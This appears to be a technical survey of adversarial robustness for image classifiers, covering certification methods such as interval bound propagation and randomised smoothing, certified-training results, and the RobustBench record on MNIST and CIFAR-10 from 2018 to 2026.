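Suppose an image has only two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, and its margin is 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, which equals 0.5 without a perturbation. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the adversary lowers the margin most by reducing x₁ and raising x₂, each by ε, which lowers it by 2ε + ε = 3ε. For ε = 0.1, the lower bound is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which proves that no perturbation within the budget can change the label. For ε = 0.2, the bound is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the proof fails. The bound is exact because the margin is linear, and the perturbed image (0.4, 0.4) has a margin of −0.1.

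A deep network alternates linear layers with a simple non-linear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Interval bound propagation (IBP) extends the calculation to such a network by tracking the lowest and highest value that each number inside it could take:

1. Each pixel starts with an interval from x − ε to x + ε, which has its centre μ at x and a radius r of ε.
2. At a linear layer with weights W and constants b, the centre passes through as an ordinary input would, and the radius passes through the absolute values of the weights:

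$$\mu_k = W\mu_{k-1} + b, \qquad r_k = |W|\,r_{k-1}$$

3. At a ReLU, IBP applies the function to both ends of the interval.
4. After the last layer, it subtracts the highest possible logit of each wrong class from the lowest possible logit of the correct class. This gives a lower bound on each margin.

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) illustrates this with the network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU output lies between 0 and 2, and so does y. This proves, without testing any inputs, that y is never negative.

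In that example the bounds are exact, but over several layers they usually become too loose. IBP treats the numbers in a layer as if each could reach its worst value independently, although they all depend on the same pixels. For example, the two-pixel margin can be calculated in two layers. The first computes a = x₁ + x₂ and c = x₁ − x₂, and the second computes 0.5a + 1.5c − 0.5, which equals 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5. For ε = 0.1, a lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and c between 0.2 and 0.6. Both are positive, so a ReLU between the layers would change nothing. IBP puts the lowest margin at 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1, half the true value of 0.2, because it combines the lowest a, which requires x₂ = 0.1, with the lowest c, which requires x₂ = 0.3.

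With ε = 0.15, the true lowest margin is 0.05, so no perturbation within this limit can change the label. But the two-layer bound is −0.1, so the verifier has to return "unknown". According to Mao and colleagues, the error of interval bound propagation (IBP) grows exponentially with the depth of the network.

### Linear relaxations and branch-and-bound

Tighter verifiers track how the numbers depend on one another. A linear relaxation bounds each number by linear functions of earlier ones instead of by two constants. In the two-pixel example, it would represent a and c as x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and combining them would again give the exact bound of 0.2.

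A ReLU whose input could be either negative or positive cannot be written as a single linear function. Suppose its input z lies between −2 and 2. IBP allows any output from 0 to 2, whatever the input. The tightest convex relaxation allows only the triangle between the ReLU and the line (z + 2)/2, which joins the ReLU's values at z = −2 and z = 2. At z = −1, the true output is 0, but the triangle allows up to 0.5 and IBP up to 2. The triangle still includes outputs that cannot occur, and these errors also add up over many layers.

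Branch-and-bound removes the remaining error by splitting one of these undecided ReLUs into two cases, negative and positive inputs. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the bounds become tighter. The verifier certifies the image if the lowest margin is above zero in both cases. Otherwise it splits another ReLU. Twenty undecided ReLUs can produce about a million cases, and a network has thousands of ReLUs. Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, therefore stops verification after 600 seconds per image, and Mao and colleagues stop after 1,000. An image that reaches the time limit counts as uncertified.

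### Certified training

Whether an image can be certified depends heavily on how the network was trained. Adversarial training uses perturbations found by an attack, so it minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound from a verifier, such as the loss calculated from the lowest margins under IBP. This favours networks for which the verifier's approximations loosen the bound only slightly. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that IBP bounds can be quite loose for an ordinary network but become tight when training uses them. Certified training usually starts with a perturbation budget of zero and raises it gradually. In De Palma's experiments, this took 80 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set.

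Researchers have generally had more success training networks with IBP, the loosest relaxation, than with tighter ones. The usual explanation is that tighter bounds change abruptly when the weights change slightly, which makes them hard to minimise. Mao and colleagues found more mixed results on CIFAR-10. CROWN-IBP, which adds linear relaxations to IBP, reached 57.11% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, compared with 55.99% for IBP, but only 32.59% at 8/255, compared with 35.28% for IBP.

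Training on IBP bounds alone sacrifices a lot of clean accuracy, so most recent methods mix IBP with attacks. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{PGD}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

SABR applies IBP only to a small box around a perturbation found by an attack. TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest, so that IBP's overestimate of the loss partly cancels the attack's underestimate. These losses are no longer guaranteed upper bounds, but this does not weaken the certificates, because a verifier checks the finished network separately. At 2/255, IBP alone reached 67.49% clean accuracy and 55.99% certified accuracy, while MTL-IBP reached 78.82% and 64.41%.

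Two methods from 2026 also use an adversarially trained network as a teacher. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) proposes AD-CERT, which trains the student to give a perturbed image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original image. An IBP loss keeps the student verifiable. De Palma's CC-Dist instead trains the student to match the teacher's activations in the layer before the logits, and applies IBP to this matching as well.

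### Limiting how fast the logits can change

Certificates can also come from the design of the network. The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If L is known, one run of the network is enough for a certificate. For the ℓ2 norm, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius as

$$\frac{z_A - z_B}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

where z_A is the highest logit and z_B the second highest. With L = 1, a lead of 0.2 proves that no perturbation shorter than about 0.14, or 36/255, can change the label.

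Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all layers gives an upper bound on L, but for ordinary networks the product is usually so large that the radius is too small to be useful. Designers therefore build networks from layers whose constant is at most 1. Many use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) extended this approach to networks with one to two billion parameters.

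A small L doesn't help if the top logit's lead over the others is also small. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) reports two training configurations for CIFAR-10. One gave 91.5% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, and the other gave 74% and 64.3%. In the first configuration, every certified radius was below the budget, but many of the images could still be robust.

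### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify ℓ2 robustness without analysing the network's internals. They construct a new classifier g from any base classifier f. To label an image, g runs f on many copies of it, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value, and returns the class that f predicts most often.

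Let pA be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to the most common class A, and pB the probability of the runner-up B. A perturbation of length r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. In the worst case, the regions of A and B end at flat boundaries at right angles to this movement. Then pA falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and pB rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The label cannot change until the two probabilities are equal, which happens at the radius

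$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two inverse values are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. At r = 0.32, half that radius, class A still has a probability of at least 74%. Cohen and colleagues proved that the guarantee is tight, so a larger radius does not follow from pA and pB alone. More noise increases the radius for given probabilities, but it also makes the images harder for f to recognise, which lowers pA.

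Many implementations use the simpler formula σΦ⁻¹(pA). It never gives a larger radius than the full formula because pB can be at most 1 − pA, as *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) notes. In the example, both formulas give the same radius because pA and pB add up to 1. If pB were 0.05, the full formula would give about 0.73 and the simpler one would still give 0.64.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a deep network, so the evaluator estimates it by sampling. *RRISE* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which replaces pA with a lower confidence bound. If 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies receive label A, pA is at least about 0.890 with 99.9% confidence. Using this bound instead of the sample proportion of 0.9 reduces the certified radius for σ = 0.5 from 0.64 to about 0.61. The certificate is wrong if the true pA lies below the bound, which has a probability of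 at most 0.1%. Across 10,000 test images, one should expect no more than about ten wrong certificates, whereas IBP certificates don't rely on sampling and so don't have this source of error.

Smoothing also takes a lot of computation because it relies on sampling. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* certified the CIFAR-10 test set using 100 noisy copies of each image to select the label and another 10,000 to estimate its probability, a total of 101 million runs of the network. The two sets of samples are separate because a class that won the small vote by luck would get an inflated estimate if the same votes were reused.

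The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier g. The base classifier f may still have an adversarial example very close to the image, because a small region of wrong answers hardly affects the vote. The guarantee therefore no longer holds if someone certifies g but then classifies images with a single run of f to save time.

### The highest certified accuracies

The table gives the best ℓ∞ results from the 2026 comparison by Melis and colleagues and the best from the earlier comparison by Mao and colleagues. All figures are percentages.

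| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Upper limit on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | AD-CERT, 2026 | 99.25 | 98.53 | 1.47 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | TAPS, from Mao and colleagues | 99.16 | 98.52 | 1.48 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | AD-CERT, 2026 | 98.85 | 93.98 | 6.02 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | TAPS, from Mao and colleagues | 98.56 | 93.95 | 6.05 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT, 2026 | 79.21 | 65.08 | 34.92 |
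| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP, from Mao and colleagues | 78.82 | 64.41 | 35.59 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84 | 40.39 | 59.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT, 2026 | 53.69 | 35.84 | 64.16 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP, from Mao and colleagues | 54.28 | 35.41 | 64.59 |

SortNet (2022) is a network designed to limit its Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm. It leads by more than four points at 8/255 but is far behind at 2/255, with 56.94% certified accuracy. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) raised SortNet's certified accuracy at 8/255 to 41.78% by adding synthetic training images, which still leaves the proven upper limit on risk at about 58%.

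Many of the other differences are too small to establish which method is better. On MNIST, AD-CERT leads TAPS by one test image at the smaller budget and three at the larger. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AD-CERT is 0.56 percentage points ahead of plain IBP, which reached 35.28% after tuning by Mao and colleagues. De Palma trained each network six times. At this setting, CC-Dist averaged 35.05%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.50, compared with 34.89% ± 0.39 without a teacher.

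Tuning can have a larger effect than the choice of method. Mao and colleagues found that the claimed advantage of newer methods shrank considerably when older methods were tuned as carefully. Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist at 2/255 with their own teacher and got a certified accuracy of 59.80%, compared with an average of 64.43% in De Palma's experiments, but they acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap. De Palma also chose the settings using the test images, as earlier papers had done. The certificates for those images remain valid, but accuracy on new images may be slightly lower.

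The next table combines two sources for ℓ2 budgets on CIFAR-10. BRONet-L, a network with orthogonal layers, comes from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). The smoothing figures come from *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023), which lists them for the original method of Cohen and colleagues.

| ℓ2 budget | Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
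|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 (0.14) | BRONet-L | 81.6 | 70.6 |
| 0.25 | Smoothing, 2019 | 75.0 | 61.0 |
| 72/255 (0.28) | BRONet-L | 81.6 | 57.2 |
| 108/255 (0.42) | BRONet-L | 81.6 | 42.5 |
| 0.5 | Smoothing, 2019 | 75.0 | 43.0 |
| 0.75 | Smoothing, 2019 | 65.0 | 32.0 |
| 1.0 | Smoothing, 2019 | 66.0 | 22.0 |

Even the 2019 version of smoothing certified as many images at the usual budget of 0.5 as BRONet-L does at a budget of 0.42, though its certificates hold only with a stated confidence. These rows probably don't show the current records. Hu and colleagues claim that LipNeXt has higher clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than earlier Lipschitz networks, and smoothing has also improved since 2019.

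### The interval between certified and attacked accuracy

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack bound the true robust accuracy only if both come from the same network. For AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Melis and colleagues report 65.08% certified accuracy and 68.39% accuracy under AutoAttack. Of the 10,000 test images, the network mislabels 2,079 without an attack and another 1,082 under attack. The verifier certifies 6,508, which leaves 331 undecided. Some of these may have adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed, and others may be robust but too difficult for the verifier to certify. The adversarial risk on the test set therefore lies between 31.61% and 34.92%.

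The width of this interval depends mostly on the training method. The table compares five networks with the same seven-layer architecture at 2/255. Accuracies are in per cent and widths in percentage points.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 | 0.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 | 3.28 |
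| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 | 3.31 |
| CC-Dist (average of six networks) | 81.59 | 70.62 | 64.43 | 6.19 |
| Adversarial training | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 | about 72 |

IBP training leaves only 11 images undecided, but the network misclassifies many others or is vulnerable to attacks on them. Adversarial training gives the highest accuracy under attack but almost no certificates. The near-zero figure in the last row comes from only the first ten test images, none of which Mao and colleagues could certify within 1,000 seconds each. That result alone would be compatible with a certified accuracy of 20%. De Palma's larger test supports the low figure. The verifier certified 1.2% of the first 500 images for a similar adversarially trained network and 64.4% for its CC-Dist student.

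The interval for adversarially trained networks is wide because the verifier's bounds are too loose to prove anything within the time limit. It is not evidence that these networks are fragile, since thorough attacks failed on most images. At 8/255, the interval for AD-CERT is narrower, from 35.84% to 36.69%. On MNIST, it runs from 93.98% to 94.64% at a budget of 0.3, and from 98.53% to 98.55% at 0.1. At 0.1, only two images are undecided, and the sampling error of about 0.12 points is larger than the interval.

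The best certified accuracy at 8/255 is 41.78%, far below the 75.28% accuracy under attack of the most robust network in Bunzel's collection. Current verifiers can prove almost nothing about adversarially trained networks like that one, so the only evidence for its robustness is failed attacks.

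## Clean and robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 from 2018 to 2026

The historical record for CIFAR-10 therefore consists of accuracies under attack. A new attack may lower the recorded accuracy of a network that has not changed.

### MNIST at a budget of 0.3

Mądry and colleagues called their MNIST networks very robust but conceded that their CIFAR-10 networks were not yet as robust. Croce and colleagues later set up leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but not for MNIST. MNIST figures therefore come from individual papers, which don't all use the same attack. The table gives accuracies in per cent at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

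| Year | Network | Clean | Robust | Attack or proof | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues | 98.8 | 89.3 | PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | none |
| 2020 | The same, re-evaluated by Croce and Hein | as above | at most 88.56 | Square, one part of AutoAttack | none |
| 2024 | TAPS, tuned by Mao and colleagues | 98.56 | at least 93.95 | proof | none |
| 2026 | AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues | 98.85 | 94.64 | AutoAttack | none |

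The later rows are networks trained for certification, so on MNIST this training has produced higher accuracy under attack than the original adversarial training, with almost the same clean accuracy. But on CIFAR-10, AD-CERT's accuracy under attack at 8/255 is 36.69%, about half the best figure.

Comparing MNIST results across papers can be misleading. *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* (2018) tests MALADE, a defence that moves an image by a series of small noisy steps before a network classifies it. In the paper's table, Mądry and colleagues' network scores 93.71% without MALADE. Adding MALADE raises accuracy against plain PGD to 95.76% but lowers the worst result over several attacks with full access to 91.54%. That worst result is not an improvement on the earlier 89.3%, because the paper's PGD attack was weaker than the one Mądry and colleagues had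 used.

High robust accuracy at 0.3 may not mean that the problem is solved. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) argued in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* that MNIST was still far from solved. They wanted a network that could be fooled only by large changes that make sense to a person, such as changes that make one digit begin to resemble another, and they tested their own model under several norms.

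### How RobustBench admits and tests defences

RobustBench provides a common record for CIFAR-10. It excludes defences with zero gradients, randomness or optimisation loops. Croce and colleagues set this rule because such defences tend to make standard attacks fail without becoming much more robust. Gradient-free attacks are weaker than gradient-based ones, and attacks tailored to one defence are hard to standardise.

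The conditions also exclude some defences that work, such as randomised smoothing, which is random by design but has sound certificates. Croce and colleagues accept that this could bias the leaderboard, but they preferred a narrower list with figures that people can trust. They say they will lift the restrictions if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded types of defence.

A new leaderboard entry needs a public paper, and its developers must share the trained network with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack on it. Developers may temporarily list their own AutoAttack result, marked as unverified. Anyone may then try a stronger or more specific attack. One column of the leaderboard shows the AutoAttack result, and another, headed "best known robust accuracy", shows the lowest accuracy under any known attack.

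Square did much better than the gradient-based attacks on the network of Xiao and colleagues. When AutoAttack's maintainers ran Square again with 30 restarts, the network's accuracy dropped from 18.50% to 7.40%. Because of this network, they also added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks.

### The CIFAR-10 record

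Zhang and colleagues made the first large advance after Mądry and colleagues, using a training loss that balances clean accuracy against robustness. Carmon and colleagues (2019) then added unlabelled photographs to the training data in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) combined additional photographs with a much larger network in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, and Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) improved slightly on those results in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*.

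Researchers next added generated images to the training data. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) used 100 million of them, and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a better image generator. The most recent large improvement came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

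The table shows this sequence at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or 0.031 for Zhang and colleagues. All figures except those in the first row come from RobustBench. MultiTargeted is an attack that some developers ran alongside AutoAttack.

| Year | Method | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Attack | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues, as reported | 87.3 | 45.8 | PGD, 20 steps | none |
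| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues, re-evaluated | 87.14 | 44.04 | AutoAttack | none |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 84.92 | 53.08 | AutoAttack | none |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 89.69 | 59.53 | AutoAttack | unlabelled photographs |
| 2020 | Gowal, Qin and colleagues | 91.10 | 65.87 | AutoAttack and MultiTargeted | photographs |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 92.23 | 66.56 | AutoAttack and MultiTargeted | photographs |
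| 2021 | Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues | 88.74 | 66.10 | AutoAttack and MultiTargeted | 100 million generated |
| 2023 | Wang, Pang and colleagues | 93.25 | 70.69 | AutoAttack | 50 million generated |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68 | 73.71 | AutoAttack | 300 million generated |
| 2024 | *MeanSparse*, default evaluation | 93.60 | 75.28 | AutoAttack | 300 million generated |
| 2024 | *MeanSparse*, adaptive evaluation | 93.60 | 73.10 | Auto-PGD adapted to the defence | 300 million generated |

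The best robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose by almost 22 percentage points between the 2018 network and October 2020, and by about 8 more by 2024. Clean accuracy, which is measured on unmodified images, also rose over the whole period.

The leaderboard has no entries newer than 2024. In 2026, Bunzel counted 98 robust networks in this category, published between 2018 and 2024, with an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. A copy of the ranking from April 2026 has no later entries either. The record covers only networks that developers submitted, so a better one could exist.

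### What raised the CIFAR-10 figure

Successive rows in the table usually differ in several ways at once, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one change. But some developers submitted versions of the same method with different data or network sizes. Most of these versions use WideResNets, a common type of image network whose name gives its depth and relative width. A WideResNet-70-16 has 70 layers and is 16 times as wide as the basic design.

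| Change | Network | Robust accuracy before and after (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional photographs, same 2020 method | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14 → 65.87 | +8.73 |
| 100 million generated images, 2021, against none, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14 → 66.10 | +8.96 |
| Better generator and half as many images, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 66.10 → 70.69 | +4.59 |
| Larger network, same 2021 method and data | PreActResNet-18 → WideResNet-28-10 | 58.50 → 63.38 | +4.88 |
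| Larger still, same 2021 method and data | WideResNet-28-10 → WideResNet-70-16 | 63.38 → 66.10 | +2.72 |
| Larger network and six times as many images, 2024 | WideResNet-70-16 → WideResNet-94-16 | 70.69 → 73.71 | +3.02 |

The first row gives the clearest measurement of the effect of additional photographs, which also raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%. The leaderboard has no comparable pair of results, with and without the additional photographs, for Carmon and colleagues. Their robust accuracy is 6.45 points higher than that of Zhang and colleagues, but the two results come from different networks as well as different training data.

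Unlabelled photographs are useful because a classifier trained on the labelled ones can supply the missing labels. Generated images remove the need to find more photographs. Training with 100 million of them gave about the same robust accuracy as training with the additional photographs, but clean accuracy was lower, at 88.74% compared with 92.23% for Rebuffi and colleagues. Increasing the number of generated images had only a modest effect on robust accuracy, since Rebuffi and colleagues had already reached 64.20% on the same type of network with one million. The better generator of 2023 improved robust accuracy by more and raised clean accuracy to 93.25%. RobustBench doesn't count generated images as extra data, so it marks even networks trained on hundreds of millions of them as using "no extra data".

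A larger network seems to help mainly when there is enough data. Without additional images, Gowal, Qin and colleagues got 56.82% robust accuracy from a WideResNet-34-20 and 57.14% from a WideResNet-70-16. With additional photographs, going from a WideResNet-28-10 to a WideResNet-70-16 added 3.11 points. The networks in the second pair differ more in size, which explains part of the larger gain.

### MeanSparse and its adaptive evaluation

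*MeanSparse* modifies a network after adversarial training and leaves its weights unchanged. At each layer, a network produces a number of channels, which are grids of values that respond to some pattern in the image. One pass over the training images gives the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel, which took under two minutes for two large CIFAR-10 networks. Before every activation function, the method then replaces values near the mean with the mean itself:

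$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For a channel with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, setting α to 0.25 changes every value from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.2 and leaves a value of 0.35 unchanged. The reasoning is that values near the mean are so common that they reveal little about the class, but an adversary can use small changes there. On one network, α = 0.25 raised accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy from 73.87% to 74.74%. At α = 0.5, that accuracy fell to 72.37%, and the method also removed useful information and lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points.

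MeanSparse raised the AutoAttack accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' best network from 73.71% to 75.28%. But the output is constant inside the flattened band, so the gradient there is zero. The MeanSparse paper acknowledges that this masks gradients, and addresses the problem with two tests on a small ResNet-18. The first used Square, an attack that needs no gradients, and MeanSparse raised accuracy under it from 57.37% to 60.30% at α = 0.2. The second used an attack designed for MeanSparse, which avoids perturbations that alter the values inside the band. This attack lowered accuracy only from 53.89% to 53.56%, compared with 51.56% for the network without MeanSparse.

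That attack still calculated its gradients through the flat band. The adaptive evaluation on RobustBench instead approximated them, as Athalye and colleagues had done for thermometer encoding. It reduced the large network's accuracy to 73.10%, 0.61 points below the network without MeanSparse. A second CIFAR-10 network shows the same reversal. Its accuracy is 71.07% without MeanSparse. With MeanSparse, it is 72.08% under AutoAttack and 68.94% under the adaptive attack. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures on RobustBench are 42.67%, 44.78% and 42.25%.

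MeanSparse's apparent gain was therefore at least mostly gradient masking, which AutoAttack's warning did not detect. RobustBench ranks the unmodified network of Bartoldson and colleagues first, with 73.71% robust accuracy. Bunzel ranks by AutoAttack alone, so MeanSparse stays first at 75.28%. The MeanSparse network's adversarial risk is at least 26.90%, rather than the 24.72% implied by AutoAttack.

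In 2021, *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* added a new component to the best network of Rebuffi and colleagues, which had a robust accuracy of 66.56%. The combined network's robust accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack. Adding adversarial images made for the original network to the evaluation lowered this to 64.20%, below the original network's robust accuracy.

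### The scaling study and its ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far more computation could improve adversarial training. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million images from seven versions of image generators. They measured the quality of the generated images by FID, which compares their statistics with those of real images and is zero when the two match. FID ranged from 35.54 for the worst version to 1.65 for the best. With rare exceptions, a network saw each image only once, to separate the effect of more data from that of repetition.

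They then fitted formulas for the loss on perturbed test images. For perfect generated data, two of their three approaches reduce to

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the training runs. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large they become. For imperfect data, the formulas make the remaining loss depend on FID as well.

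According to the fits, the network of Wang, Pang and colleagues was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same amount of computation, a WideResNet-82-8 with less than a third of the parameters, trained on more images, reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. A larger training run then produced the record of 73.71%. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%.

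The remaining loss corresponds to an accuracy ceiling of about 90%, assuming unlimited data of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that approaching that ceiling would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time. Their record network took a little over 10²¹ operations. They conclude that scaling alone is impractical and that progress needs better training algorithms and architectures.

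The impracticality is better supported than the exact ceiling. The formulas predicted the loss well for two quality levels left out of one of the fits, but those runs were of ordinary size, and the ceiling is 16 points above the accuracy of any network trained so far. The ceiling also applies to one family of networks and one training method, and a different method could have a different E. The accuracies in the fit come from a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to give accuracies about one point higher than AutoAttack does.

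### People and the perturbed images

To find out why a ceiling might exist, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their record network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 assigned each perturbed image to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the original images.

On average, their accuracy was 25% lower on the perturbed images than on the originals. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole perturbed test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 labelled 44.12% of the 2,629 images correctly, so its accuracy under the same assumption would be 85.31%.

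An image counted as valid if two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, suggesting that the attack had made the image look like that class. The others no longer showed any clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.49%.

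This is direct evidence on whether the usual budget of 8/255 can change an image's true label, which Suggala and colleagues had left open. For some images it apparently can, at least when the attack targets a very robust network. Attacks on standard networks seldom change the true label, because a much less meaningful change is enough to fool them. Some of the robust network's remaining errors may therefore be ones a careful person would also make.

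The study is small, and the participants were the researchers. They also made mistakes on the original photographs, so the attack doesn't account for all of the missing 9.5 points. The 90.46% figure applies only to images made to fool one network. It isn't a human robust accuracy, because nobody searched for perturbations that would fool these people. Bartoldson and colleagues note that it is close to the fitted ceiling, but the two numbers measure different things and could agree by coincidence.

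### Small networks in 2026

Much current research uses networks far smaller than those at the top of the leaderboard. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a module to a ResNet-18 that learns which channels to weaken. During training, the module also produces a version with those signals amplified, as an example of what the network should avoid. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.28% to 47.28%, and clean accuracy fell from 85.04% to 84.37%. The best earlier add-on module in the paper's comparison reached 46.21% robust accuracy.

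Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD rose much more, from 49.12% to 58.66%. Since only three of those nine and a half points remain under AutoAttack, the module seems mostly to have made PGD less effective. The remaining gain could be real, but *MeanSparse* also looked sound on a ResNet-18 until someone tried a better adaptive attack.

A robust accuracy of 47.28% would rank 78th on RobustBench. Networks of similar size on the leaderboard have scored higher, including a ResNet-18 from 2022 that reached 52.48% without extra or generated training data and a PreActResNet-18 from 2021 that reached 58.50% after training on 100 million generated images. The new module improves on a baseline that is 29 points below the record.

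Comparisons that keep the data and the network fixed let researchers attribute a difference in accuracy to the method. They also need little computing. In the MeanSparse experiments, adversarial training of a ResNet-18 took about six hours on one graphics processor. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe leaving out additional data as a conventional condition for a fair comparison. Their method, tested on two small networks and a WideResNet-28-10, aims to improve clean and robust accuracy together, partly by weakening the training perturbations for images very close to the decision boundary.

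The record, by contrast, comes from large networks trained on hundreds of millions of generated images. A three-point gain on a ResNet-18 would raise the record only if it persisted at that scale. It might not, because more data and a larger network may already have corrected the same weakness.

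## How the result depends on the allowed perturbation

The CIFAR-10 record above applies only to ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. With a different size limit or norm, the same networks have different robust accuracies and often rank differently.

### Robust accuracy at every budget

Göpfert and Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed replacing the single figure with a curve that covers all budgets. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel the image x, with d(x) = 0 if the classifier is wrong from the start. The robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of the n test images for which d(x) is larger than ε:

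$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{d(x_i) > \varepsilon\}$$

Attacks such as FAB search for this smallest perturbation, so running one of them on every test image estimates the whole curve. If the attack misses smaller perturbations, its estimate of d(x) is too large and the estimated curve is too high.

MadryLab, Mądry's research group, published accuracies at several perturbation budgets for ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly after 100 steps of PGD with an ℓ2 budget. The first network had standard training, and the other three had adversarial training with the budget shown.

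| ℓ2 budget in the test | Standard | Trained at 0.25 | Trained at 0.5 | Trained at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 95.25 | 92.77 | 90.83 | 81.62 |
| 0.25 | 7.34 | 81.19 | 82.31 | 75.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 62.13 | 70.11 | 68.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 20.66 | 40.22 | 52.61 |
| 2.0 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 4.97 | 18.05 |

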